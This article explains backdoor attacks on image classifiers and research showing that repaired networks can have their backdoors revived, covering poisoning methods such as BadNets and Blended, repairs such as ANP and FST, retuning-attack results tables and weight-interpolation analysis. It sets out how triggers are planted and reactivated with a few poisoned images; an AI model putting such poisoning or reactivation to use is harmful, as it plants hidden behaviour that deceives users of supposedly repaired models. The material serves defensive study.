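# How backdoors return in neural networks after repair

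## Backdoors, repairs and the score that declares them gone

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that someone has trained into it. The network behaves as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The term comes from conventional software, where a backdoor is concealed code that lets in anyone who types the right password. A neural network has no such line of code to look for, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The backdoor is located among the weights that produce the network's normal behaviour.

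Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how a backdoored network could reach its users. Training can take weeks of computing, so many people pay another company to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. They then test the network on images they have kept back, but those images don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored network passes. In one experiment the trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on a traffic sign. The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

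A user who distrusts a network can try to repair it by changing its weights so that the trigger stops working. Several published repairs cut the trigger's effect to almost nothing. But since 2024, experimenters have restored the effect in many repaired networks by retraining them slightly or slightly altering the trigger.

### Planting a backdoor by poisoning

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The attacker takes 5% of the training pictures, stamps a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in the lower right corner of each, and changes the label to class 0. A network trained normally on the resulting data classifies 94.04% of ordinary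 test pictures correctly, but assigns 99.99% of checkerboard pictures to class 0. A network trained only on clean data scores 95.07% on ordinary pictures, and the difference of about one point is too small to raise suspicion without a clean network for comparison.

The network learns the checkerboard because nothing else in a poisoned picture predicts its label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, checked this by stamping the checkerboard only on pictures that already belonged to the target class. The attack mostly failed. Even when they poisoned 25% of those pictures, it succeeded more than half the time for only one target class. The network could already recognise the pictures from their content, so the checkerboard did little to help it predict the label.

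Two scores describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Turner and colleagues count it only over test inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's. With $\theta$ for the weights, $f_\theta$ for the model, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $c$ for the attacker's label, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for each test input and its true label, it is

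$$\text{ASR}(\theta, T) = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq c \text{ and } f_\theta(T(x_i)) = c\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq c\}}.$$

The condition $y_i \neq c$ excludes pictures that belong to the target class. Without it, a ten-class model with no backdoor would score about 10%. ASR counts only misclassifications into the target class, so a repaired model that labels every checkerboard picture a frog, when frog is not the target, has an ASR of zero but is still badly wrong.

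Four attacks recur in the experiments on image classifiers. BadNets uses the visible patch just described. Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a faint pattern $t$ into the whole picture $x$, so the poisoned input is $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda t$ for some small $\lambda$. With pattern triggers, Chen and colleagues reached an ASR above 90% with only about 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition training set of some 600,000.

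SSBA, described in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses an encoder network to hide the same short string in each picture as invisible noise, which differs from picture to picture. The label-consistent attack, the main proposal of Turner and colleagues, avoids wrong labels, which could reveal that a dataset is poisoned. The attacker uses only pictures of the target class, distorts each slightly so that a network struggles to recognise its content, and then adds the trigger. The labels look right to a human inspector, and the network relies on the trigger instead of the content.

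### How the repairs work

A defender typically has the suspect network and a few clean images but does not know the trigger. The repairs differ in how they try to remove the backdoor using only these.

Pruning deletes neurons. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, started from an oddity. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by small factors, choosing the factors that did most damage on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down sooner than clean ones, and their errors piled up on the target class although no image carried the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that the neurons behind the backdoor stay silent on clean images and a small push switches them on. Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and solves

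$$\min_{\mathbf{m}}\left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b}) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\boldsymbol\delta,\boldsymbol\xi}\mathcal{L}\big((\mathbf{m}+\boldsymbol\delta)\odot\mathbf{w},(1+\boldsymbol\xi)\odot\mathbf{b}\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on clean images, $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are weights and biases, and $\boldsymbol\delta$ and $\boldsymbol\xi$ are the bounded, damaging changes. The first term rewards accuracy, the second stability under the worst push, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. ANP then removes the neurons whose masks end up low. A ResNet-18, the mid-sized image network in many of these experiments, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons to mask, so 500 clean images are enough.

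Plain fine-tuning, which here means further training on clean images, is unreliable. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) includes a case in which the trigger varies with the input. Plain fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 68.53% to 66.97%, while the paper's own variant, FT-SAM, lowered it to 1.47%. FT-SAM looks for weights that still give low error when they are changed slightly, which forces larger changes than plain fine-tuning makes. FST (feature shift tuning) resets the network's last layer to random values and fine-tunes so that the internal features move away from the old ones.

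Adversarial unlearning alternates between two steps. It searches for small input changes that make the network err, because some of them may resemble the trigger. It then trains the network to give the right label despite those changes. I-BAU and SAU both work this way, but SAU focuses on changes that fool both the original backdoored network and the one being repaired.

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse computes a pattern that would make the network assign any image to that class, then uses an anomaly test to flag the class with a suspicious pattern. The defender then trains the network to ignore that pattern or prunes the neurons that respond to it. BTI-DBF separates the features the network needs for clean images, trains a generator to imitate the trigger using the remaining features, and fine-tunes the network on the imitations with correct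 labels. Li and colleagues pointed out that searching for one pattern that works on every image assumes such a pattern exists, which is not true of SSBA.

In neural attention distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's attention maps. These maps show where in an image the network's intermediate layers respond most strongly.

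### Low ASR as the test of success

Wu and Wang's results show the kind of evidence papers in this field use to argue that a repair has worked. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.97% to 0.45% for BadNets and from 100% to 0.46% for Blended. Clean accuracy dropped by an average of 1.47 percentage points across six attacks. Plain fine-tuning at a low learning rate left Blended's ASR at 47.17%. Doubling the learning rate lowered it to 10.20%, but average accuracy then fell by 7.04 points. ANP performs best on these numbers, and Wu and Wang conclude that it "effectively removes the injected backdoor".

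The field understandably settled on ASR, which measures what the attacker wanted, takes very little compute, and puts pruned and distilled networks on the same scale. But ASR can only be computed in the laboratory, where the trigger is known. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, and has to trust that a repair that scored well on known triggers will do the same on an unknown one.

But a near-zero $\text{ASR}(\theta, T)$ after repair covers only one trigger $T$ and one setting of the weights $\theta$. It doesn't measure $\text{ASR}(\theta, T')$ for a slightly different trigger $T'$, or $\text{ASR}(\theta', T)$ after a small change of the weights to $\theta'$. Both changes are plausible. Attackers already vary the trigger. Min and colleagues, for example, blend their Blended pattern in at a ratio of 0.1 for training and 0.2 at test time, because a stronger pattern works better. ANP is based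 on the finding that a small change to the weights can activate the backdoor with no trigger present. Wu and Wang used that finding to choose which neurons to delete, but the success rates they report for the pruned network are for its unperturbed weights.

### Reactivation and persistence

If a trigger works on a network after repair, either the repair never stopped it or something has brought it back. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports examples of both under a single repair, Neural Cleanse. Against BadNets, Neural Cleanse cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 93.79% to 2.01%, but a small change to the trigger then raised it to 96.78%. This is called reactivation, because the behaviour returned after it had all but vanished by the standard test.

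Against Blended, ASR was 99.76% both before and after the repair. The altered trigger reached 99.93%, but this isn't evidence that the backdoor returned, because it had persisted through the repair. The same happened with three more of the seven attacks in the comparison, including SSBA, and in all four cases the ASR before and after the repair agrees to the second decimal. Neural Cleanse most likely found no suspicious pattern and left the weights unchanged.

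An average ASR can hide whether a repair removed each backdoor. Neural Cleanse almost completely removed three of the seven backdoors and failed completely on the other four, which gives a mean ASR of 57.18%. NAD only weakened the Blended backdoor, leaving its ASR at 47.64%, so a later rise from there is partly a return and partly the remainder of the original backdoor.

Researchers found that backdoors can persist through retraining before they found that repaired backdoors can be reactivated. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its last three layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When they retrained an American network without a backdoor in the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7%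 to 70.2%. So most of the damage came from the backdoor, which retraining had weakened but not removed. Nobody had tried to repair the network first, so the experiment has no bearing on reactivation.

### Who could bring a backdoor back

The most powerful attacker can retrain the repaired model on triggered examples. This is a slightly odd threat, since anyone able to rewrite the weights could also plant a new backdoor, and Min and colleagues themselves call it impractical for a real attacker. Retraining is useful as a measurement, because how quickly the behaviour returns may show how much of it the repair left behind.

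An attacker who can send inputs but not change the weights is a more realistic danger. This attacker knows the original trigger and looks for a version of it that works again. How hard this is depends on what the attacker can see. Zhu, Liang and Wu consider three attackers. The first can read the weights. The second sees only the model's output scores and may send up to 10,000 queries per image. The third repairs other backdoored models, finds an altered trigger that works on them, and then uses it on the target.

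The last possibility is that a user unintentionally brings the backdoor back by fine-tuning a repaired model on clean data for a new task, with no attacker involved at that stage. This situation is fairly common. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners who download a pretrained model from a platform such as Hugging Face, purify it, and then fine-tune it for their own purposes. Testing whether ASR rises during that fine-tuning requires separate experiments, because these users have no poisoned images and retraining on such images doesn't reproduce what they do.

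### The clean reference model

Retraining a repaired network on checkerboard pictures labelled class 0 repeats what the original attacker did, so a rise in ASR may mean that the training revived an old backdoor or that it taught a new one. To tell which, an experimenter can give the same training to a clean reference model, a comparable network that never had a backdoor. The rise in ASR is evidence of a leftover backdoor only to the extent that the clean model learns the behaviour less easily.

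This makes the number of poisoned images in the retraining test important. Min and colleagues justify the test by saying that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor from it, but that holds only for the small number of images they chose. They warn that ten BadNets images would significantly raise a clean CIFAR-10 model's ASR, and they use five. The test might miss a remaining backdoor if it used too few images, and every network would appear to have one if it used too many.

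Altered triggers need the control just as much, for a different reason. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input, known as adversarial examples, can fool almost any image classifier, whether or not it has a backdoor. When Zhu, Liang and Wu searched for altered triggers with full access to the weights, they reached an average ASR of 93.92% on repaired CIFAR-10 models, but the same search reached 85.00% on clean models. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the figures were 71.04% and 39.76%. The larger gap on Tiny ImageNet is much better evidence that some of the backdoor survived the repair, even though the ASR on repaired models is lower.

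The pruning or extra training used to repair a network might by itself make the network easier to retrain or fool than an untouched clean one. The strictest control would be to put the clean network through the same repair before testing both.

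## Retraining repaired image classifiers on a few poisoned images

Training on poisoned images plants a backdoor, so one way to test a repair is to retrain the repaired classifier on a few poisoned images and measure how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rises. Min and colleagues call this the Retuning Attack (RA). Other researchers had already used similar retraining to undo the safety training of language models.

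For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues put together 1,000 training pictures, 2% of the training set. Nearly all are ordinary, correctly labeled pictures, which keep the network's clean accuracy from falling during the test. The rest, which carry the original trigger and the attacker's label, number five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the label-consistent attack. The researchers trained each repaired network on this set for five epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.01. They then measured ASR again and averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds.

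RA trains the network on poisoned images far less often than the original attack did. The original attack poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, and training ran for 100 epochs, so the network processed a poisoned image 250,000 times. It does so 25 times in the BadNets version of RA and five times in the Blended version.

Two controls, a clean reference model and a network repaired by Exact Purification (EP), went through the same retraining. EP assumes that the defender knows the real trigger. The defender stamps it on 10% of the clean pictures available for the repair, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the backdoored network on the result for 20 epochs. No real defender has the trigger, so EP is useful only for comparison. It shows roughly how a backdoored network behaves in the test after about the best repair possible.

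### Results on ResNet-18

The table gives ASR in per cent before and after RA, for ResNet-18 networks whose attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
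| Repaired with FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |
| Repaired with EP | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Clean reference model | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |

All 20 combinations of an ordinary repair and an attack ended with an attack success rate above 50%. With BadNets, retraining on five poisoned images raised the rate to 100% in all five repaired networks, including the one repaired with FST, which had started at 0.78%. Retraining the clean model on the same five images left it at 0.20%, slightly below where it began.

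Retraining did not noticeably reduce the networks' accuracy on clean images. The BadNets network repaired with FST had a clean accuracy of 93.89% before RA and 93.92% after it, so a user who tested it only on clean images would have no reason to suspect a change.

ASR before retraining, the field's usual score for a repair, did not predict ASR afterwards. Averaged over the four attacks, FST had the lowest ASR of any repair in the table, at 0.66%, compared with 1.34% for EP. After RA, FST's average was 93.94% and EP's was 2.22%.

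Min and colleagues also ran RA on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, starting from networks that others had pretrained on a much larger set of photographs. They used more poisoned pictures (25 for BadNets, 10 for Blended and 35 for SSBA) but a learning rate ten times lower, and they report results for three of the ordinary repairs. The backdoors came back, though less completely than on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ASR after RA ranged from 46.10% for BTI-DBF on SSBA to 100% for FST on Blended. On Tiny ImageNet it ranged from 38.13% to 99.41%. ASR for the clean models never exceeded 2.72%.

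### Cases that the averages hide

In their main text, Min and colleagues plot averages over the attacks and conclude that "all purification methods quickly recover backdoor ASR". That describes the averages fairly, but the individual results in their appendix include a number of networks on which RA worked poorly. These are the CIFAR-10 cases in which ASR stayed below 35%. ResNet-50 is a deeper version of ResNet-18, DenseNet-161 is a deep network with a different pattern of connections, and the poisoning rate is the share of training images that the original attacker poisoned.

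| Network and poisoning rate | Repair | Attack | ASR before RA | ASR after RA | Clean model after RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 5% | I-BAU | BadNets | 1.23 | 17.94 | 4.10 |
| ResNet-50, 5% | I-BAU | Label-consistent | 3.91 | 23.73 | 4.44 |
| ResNet-50, 5% | FT-SAM | Label-consistent | 3.73 | 17.96 | 4.44 |
| DenseNet-161, 5% | FT-SAM | Label-consistent | 2.52 | 12.23 | 4.44 |
| DenseNet-161, 5% | BTI-DBF | Blended | 1.80 | 26.20 | 1.27 |
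| ResNet-18, 10% | FT-SAM | Blended | 0.79 | 32.16 | 8.12 |
| ResNet-18, 1% | ANP | Blended | 0.29 | 0.82 | 2.77 |

For I-BAU on ResNet-50, the retraining almost fully restored Blended (98.49%) and SSBA (92.94%) but had much less effect on the other two attacks. The average of about 58% obscures this difference.

Each of these repairs failed on at least one network. I-BAU held BadNets to 17.94% on ResNet-50, but BadNets reached 100% on ResNet-18 and 91.40% on DenseNet-161. FT-SAM did well against the label-consistent attack on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, but the attack reached 97.91% on ResNet-18.

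The repair may have removed more of the backdoor from these networks, or the retraining may have been too weak to revive it. Min and colleagues used the same number of poisoned images for every architecture, and two images that revive a backdoor in ResNet-18 might not be enough in DenseNet-161. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

Even with these cases included, the backdoor usually returned. The appendix covers 93 combinations of ordinary repair, attack, network and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, excluding two in which the repair had failed from the start. ASR after RA exceeded 50% in 80 of them. In all but one, it exceeded 8.12%, the highest figure for any clean model on CIFAR-10. The exception was ANP against Blended at 1% poisoning, which ended at 0.82%.

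### How many poisoned pictures the test can use

Write $R_n(\theta)$ for the ASR that a network with weights $\theta$ reaches after retraining with $n$ poisoned pictures. The evidence for a leftover backdoor is the gap

$$G(n) = R_n(\theta_{\text{repaired}}) - R_n(\theta_{\text{clean}}).$$

The gap can be large only for intermediate values of $n$. For FST on BadNets, $G(5)$ is 99.8 points, close to the maximum.

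That middle range seems narrow. Min and colleagues ruled out ten BadNets pictures as too many, but they don't say how far ten would raise a clean model's ASR, and they publish no curve of ASR against the number of pictures. A curve would be more informative than a single point because it would show how many more pictures a clean network needs than a repaired one to reach the same ASR. It would also help explain the odd cases on the deeper networks, where slightly more pictures might have revived the backdoor without teaching it to the clean model.

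The right number of poisoned pictures also depends on the trigger. One Blended picture has about as much effect as several BadNets pictures, possibly because the pattern covers the whole image. SSBA needs ten, which makes sense because its trigger looks different in every picture. Blended is hard to calibrate because even one picture, the minimum, moves the clean model from 0.90% to 8.12%. In the experiments at 1% poisoning, the clean ResNet-18 went from 0.90% to only 2.77%. The original poisoning rate doesn't affect a clean model, so the difference is probably due to chance, and a gap of a few points on Blended means very little.

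### What fast relearning proves

Min and colleagues conclude from the rapid rise in ASR that traces of the backdoor survive the repair. But the repair may instead have made the network quicker to learn any new rule, in which case RA would be measuring a side effect of the repair.

The clean model's slow learning rules out only the simplest version of this, in which five pictures would be enough to teach the trigger to any trained network. The clean model was never repaired, so its learning speed doesn't show what repairs do.

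EP is a closer comparison. It starts from the same backdoored weights as the other repairs and fine-tunes them for 20 epochs, as I-BAU and FT-SAM do, yet RA barely raises the resulting network's ASR. So a network doesn't relearn a backdoor quickly just because it once had one and was then fine-tuned. EP is especially useful to compare with BTI-DBF, because both train the network on triggered pictures with correct labels, though EP uses the real trigger and BTI-DBF an imitation. RA raised the average ASR from 1.34% to 2.22% after EP, and from 1.55% to 92.09% after BTI-DBF.

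However, EP has a weakness as a control. The network has just spent 20 epochs learning that this particular trigger doesn't predict the label, so it might resist this trigger but quickly learn any other. Min and colleagues attribute its resistance to how far its weights have moved from the backdoored ones, and they designed their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), to achieve the same without the real trigger. But the RA results alone don't rule out the simpler possibility that EP has only trained the network to ignore this trigger.

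Retraining a repaired network on a trigger it has never seen would directly test whether the old backdoor is why it relearns the old trigger quickly. If the network learned the new trigger as slowly as a clean model does, the old backdoor would have to be the cause. Putting a clean network through the same repair and then RA would be nearly as good a test. Min and colleagues report neither experiment.

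Their appendix does contain some evidence on the question, though they don't use it this way. They ran RA on ResNet-18 networks with three different poisoning rates. For SSBA the retraining used the same ten pictures' worth of poison each time, so the main difference between the networks is how heavily the original attacker had poisoned them. These are the ASRs after RA:

| Repair | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
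|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 48.21 | 82.74 | 91.92 |
| I-BAU | 58.04 | 93.99 | 97.32 |
| FT-SAM | 55.51 | 72.20 | 81.59 |
| FST | 80.23 | 85.53 | 93.91 |
| BTI-DBF | 36.84 | 68.57 | 93.82 |

ASR rises with the original poisoning rate for all five repairs. ANP on Blended follows the same pattern, with ASR going from 0.82% to 54.93% to 76.96%. This is what one would expect if RA revives something left over from the original attack. If the repairs only made networks quicker to learn, there would be no obvious reason for the original poisoning rate to matter so much.

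FT-SAM on Blended broke the pattern between the 5% and 10% poisoning rates, falling from 78.93% to 32.16%, and most of the BadNets results are too close to 100% to show any trend. The repairs may also have changed the weights by different amounts at each poisoning rate. Still, the pattern and EP together make a leftover backdoor the more likely explanation for most of the rise. They don't show how much of the backdoor is left, because a network that returns to 100% after 25 encounters with a poisoned picture may have kept the whole mechanism or only enough of it to speed up the retraining.

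### The 2026 repeat

Zhu and colleagues repeated RA in 2026 on networks repaired with BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, using a wider range of attacks. They report that ASR rose above 80% "in most cases" while clean models resisted the same retraining. This supports the 2024 finding and extends it to SAU, which Min and colleagues hadn't tested. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of SAU networks after retraining ranged from 45.20% to 96.90% across all ten attacks.

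The detailed results are more mixed than the summary. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR after RA exceeded 80% in 24 of 30 combinations of these three repairs and ten attacks. It did so in 12 of 30 on CIFAR-10 and in 7 of 27 on a dataset of German traffic signs. In three of the 12 CIFAR-10 cases, ASR was already above 80% before the retraining, so they aren't reactivation. One of these was ANP against Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct and poisons only 0.05% of the training set. Its ASR was 97.52% before RA and 99.34% after, so the backdoor had persisted through the repair.

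The two papers disagree most about ANP against BadNets on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Min and colleagues measured 100% attack success after RA, at both 5% and 10% poisoning. Zhu and colleagues measured 3.60% at 10% poisoning, with the same number of poisoned images for retraining, possibly because they pruned harder. Their ANP network lost 3.75 points of clean accuracy, compared with 0.44 points for Min and colleagues' network at the same poisoning rate. But low attack success doesn't require a large loss of accuracy, since another pruning method, RNP, ended at 1.66% in Zhu and colleagues' test with no loss.

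The retraining itself may also have differed. Zhu and colleagues report using clean pictures equal to 0.02% of the training set in RA, which would be ten pictures on CIFAR-10, while Min and colleagues used about a thousand. Five epochs on so few pictures would update the weights far fewer times. The 0.02% could be a misprint for 2%, since Zhu and colleagues say they followed the original procedure. Either way, ANP's resistance to RA didn't carry over to Tiny ImageNet, where the BadNets backdoor's success rate returned to 91.50%.

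Even fine-tuning a network on the real trigger with correct labels, as EP does, doesn't guarantee a low ASR after RA. Zhu and colleagues tested their own version of EP, which they call idealised backdoor unlearning (IBU). On CIFAR-10, its ASR after RA was at most 2.60% for eight of the ten attacks, but it was 26.10% for ISSBA (another name for SSBA) and 70.80% for Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in the picture. BTI-DBF did better on ISSBA, at 2.30%, although it has to estimate the trigger.

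The Refool result is difficult to interpret because the tables don't include a clean model. RA used two Refool pictures, and perhaps a network with no trace of the trigger can learn it from two. The networks repaired with BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU ended with ASRs between 75.00% and 88.70%, not far above the IBU network, which is only weak evidence that the old backdoor survived. The network repaired with RNP reached only 26.98%, so two pictures aren't enough for every network. The Narcissus comparison is much clearer. Two poisoned pictures raised the BTI-DBF network's ASR from 1.44% to 95.42%, while the IBU network ended at 2.60%.

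## The line in weight space between repaired and backdoored models

The Retuning Attack (RA) revived the backdoor in most networks after ordinary repairs, but it had little effect after Exact Purification (EP). Min and colleagues think this is because ordinary repairs leave the weights close to those of the backdoored network, so a little retraining leads back to it, while EP moves the weights much further away. Their evidence comes from mixing the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks in different proportions and measuring how well the trigger works on each mixture.

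### Loss landscapes and basins

A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so each setting of them is a point in a space with 11 million dimensions. At every point the network has some loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower. Treating loss as height turns the space into a landscape. Training moves downhill in short steps, each in the direction that lowers loss fastest. A basin is a region of low loss with higher ground around it.

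The loss landscape depends on the data used to measure the loss. For example, a backdoored network has very low loss on checkerboard pictures with the attacker's label, and very high loss on the same pictures with their correct labels.

Researchers cannot survey all 11 million dimensions of weight space, so they look at slices, often the straight line between two trained networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of a network on the same pictures in different random orders, then measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of their weights. When two CIFAR-10 networks trained separately from the start, the worst mixtures did no better than guessing, although each network worked well alone. When they shared the first 2,000 steps, about 3% of training, error barely rose anywhere on the line. Researchers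 call such a pair linearly mode connected, where a mode is a low-loss solution.

Fine-tuning often produces a network that is linearly connected to the original. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 pictures containing a three-by-three-pixel box whose position gave away the label. The networks came to rely on the box, and their accuracy dropped substantially when its position was random. Lubana and colleagues argue that two networks with no linear connection must rely on different features of the input. They warn that fine-tuning on clean pictures, which usually preserves the connection, may also preserve the reliance on the box. But linearly connected networks can also rely on different features.

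### Mixing a backdoored network with its repaired version

Let $W_0$ be the weights of the backdoored network and $W_1$ those of its repaired version. A mixture of the two has weights

$$W_t = (1-t)W_0 + tW_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and its backdoor error is $1 - \text{ASR}(W_t, T)$, the share of triggered pictures on which the attack fails. Min and colleagues call the line from $t=0$ to $t=1$ the backdoor-connected path.

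The line can distinguish between repaired networks that have the same attack success rate (ASR), as a toy network with one relevant weight shows. Suppose the checkerboard adds $w$ points to the score of class 0, and the rest of the picture gives the true class a lead of 2 points, so the trigger works whenever $w$ is above 2. Let $w$ be 5 in the backdoored network, −1 after an ordinary repair and −10 after a more thorough one. Both repaired networks have an ASR of zero. At $t = 0.4$, mixing the backdoored network with the first repaired network gives $w = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 2.6$, so the trigger works again. Mixing it with the second gives $w = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times (-10) = -1$, so the trigger still fails. The trigger works below $t = 0.5$ on the first line and below $t = 0.2$ on the second.

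Real networks gave results similar to the invented toy numbers. Averaged over the attacks, the networks with ordinary repairs regained more than 20% ASR once $t$ fell below 0.5. EP networks were still at or below 2% at that point, and their ASR stayed low until $t$ fell below about 0.2, where more than 80% of each weight comes from the backdoored network. Mixing the weights hardly changed accuracy on clean pictures, so it didn't simply damage the networks.

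### Why a repair might stop too early

Min and colleagues argue that an ordinary repair changes the weights until the trigger stops working, then settles at a point still near the backdoored network along the line. A few gradient steps on poisoned pictures are therefore enough to restore the backdoor, but the same steps from the EP network are not.

The first step needs more support than they give it. It is plausible for ANP because Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the best result that combined low ASR with high clean accuracy. But I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST never use the real trigger, so they can't detect when ASR becomes low and stop there. We would still need to explain why these three would end just past the point where the trigger fails. The step is more plausible for BTI-DBF, which trains the network on imitation triggers until its loss stops falling. By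 then the network may handle the imitations well while parts of its response to the real trigger remain.

### A slope, not a ridge

Min and colleagues report "significant error barriers" on the path and conclude that the backdoored and repaired networks lie in separate basins. A barrier normally means a stretch of the path where error is higher than at either end. The BadNets network's backdoor error is already 99.22% after FST, so it could rise by at most 0.78 points above the repaired end, which is too little for a sizeable barrier.

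In the standard formula, from Frankle and colleagues, barrier height is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. *Model Merging* (2026) and *BUMP* (2026) both state this definition for networks with about equal loss. The BadNets network, however, has a backdoor error of 0.01% before the FST repair and 99.22% after it. The average is 49.6%, so the formula gives a barrier of at least 49.6 points even if error climbs steadily from one end to the other.

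*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses a definition that works better when the endpoint errors differ. It measures how far the error rises above a straight line between them. For EP at $t=0.2$, that line would give a backdoor error of about 20%, but the measured error is around 98%, an excess of 78 points. For ordinary repairs just below $t=0.5$, the excess is under 30 points. This definition captures a real difference between the repairs, which is how long the error stays high before it drops.

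A ridge would obstruct retraining, but RA starts at the repaired end and moves towards lower backdoor error. With EP, there seems to be a long plateau along the way. The plateau may be misleading, because ASR depends only on the network's final choices, while retraining follows the loss, which also depends on the scores behind those choices. In the toy network, $w$ can rise from −10 to 2 without changing ASR, although the loss on poisoned pictures falls throughout.

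Min and colleagues also drew lines between EP networks and networks repaired by other methods. Backdoor error stayed high along these lines, which they take as a sign that all the repaired networks share a basin. But any network without a working backdoor has high backdoor error, and even a ten-class network that guessed at random would have an error of about 90%.

### Distance and direction

The value of $t$ is a proportion of the line, not a distance. If the line has length $L$ and the trigger starts working again at $t^*$, the repaired network is $(1-t^*)L$ away from that point. Using the approximate values above, that distance is $0.5L$ for an ordinary repair and $0.8L$ for EP. EP is therefore further from the point where its trigger returns only if its line is more than five-eighths as long as the ordinary repair's. Min and colleagues don't report the lengths, so EP may have moved the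 weights further or in a direction that disables the trigger sooner.

Distance between weights is also an awkward measure because different weights can produce the same network behaviour. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights far from where they were without changing any output, so a backdoor would survive. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) uses such reorderings in a repair that follows curved paths away from the backdoored weights and then recovers clean accuracy.

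Rescaling the repaired network's weights can change the line. Suppose the checkerboard's effect in the toy network is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, in successive layers. The backdoored network has $(a,b) = (1,5)$ and the repaired one has $(1,-1)$. Halfway between them the product is 2, which is right at the threshold. Replacing the repaired weights with $(10,-0.1)$ leaves their product at −1, so the repaired network behaves as before. But the halfway product is now about 13.5, well above the threshold. The trigger therefore returns sooner on the way from the repaired network to the backdoored one, even though the two are now further apart.

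*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting weights in this way can also change how quickly fine-tuning restores a removed capability. The speed of recovery therefore depends on how the weights encode a behaviour as well as on what the repair left behind.

### The route that retraining takes

RA lowers the loss on about a thousand pictures, nearly all of them clean. Nothing in that objective requires the weights to return to $W_0$, so RA may reach different weights in which the trigger works. One could check by comparing the direction in which RA moves the weights with the direction from $W_1$ to $W_0$. Min and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the link between the line and the actual retraining is an assumption.

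Experiments on ordinary training give reason for caution. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, measured loss along the line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights while varying the data, the starting point and the training settings. The shape of the loss curve did not reliably indicate final accuracy, and the distance between the two sets of weights did not reliably predict bumps in the curve. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) found that loss can fall steadily even along a line from starting weights to a solution that training had not reached from them.

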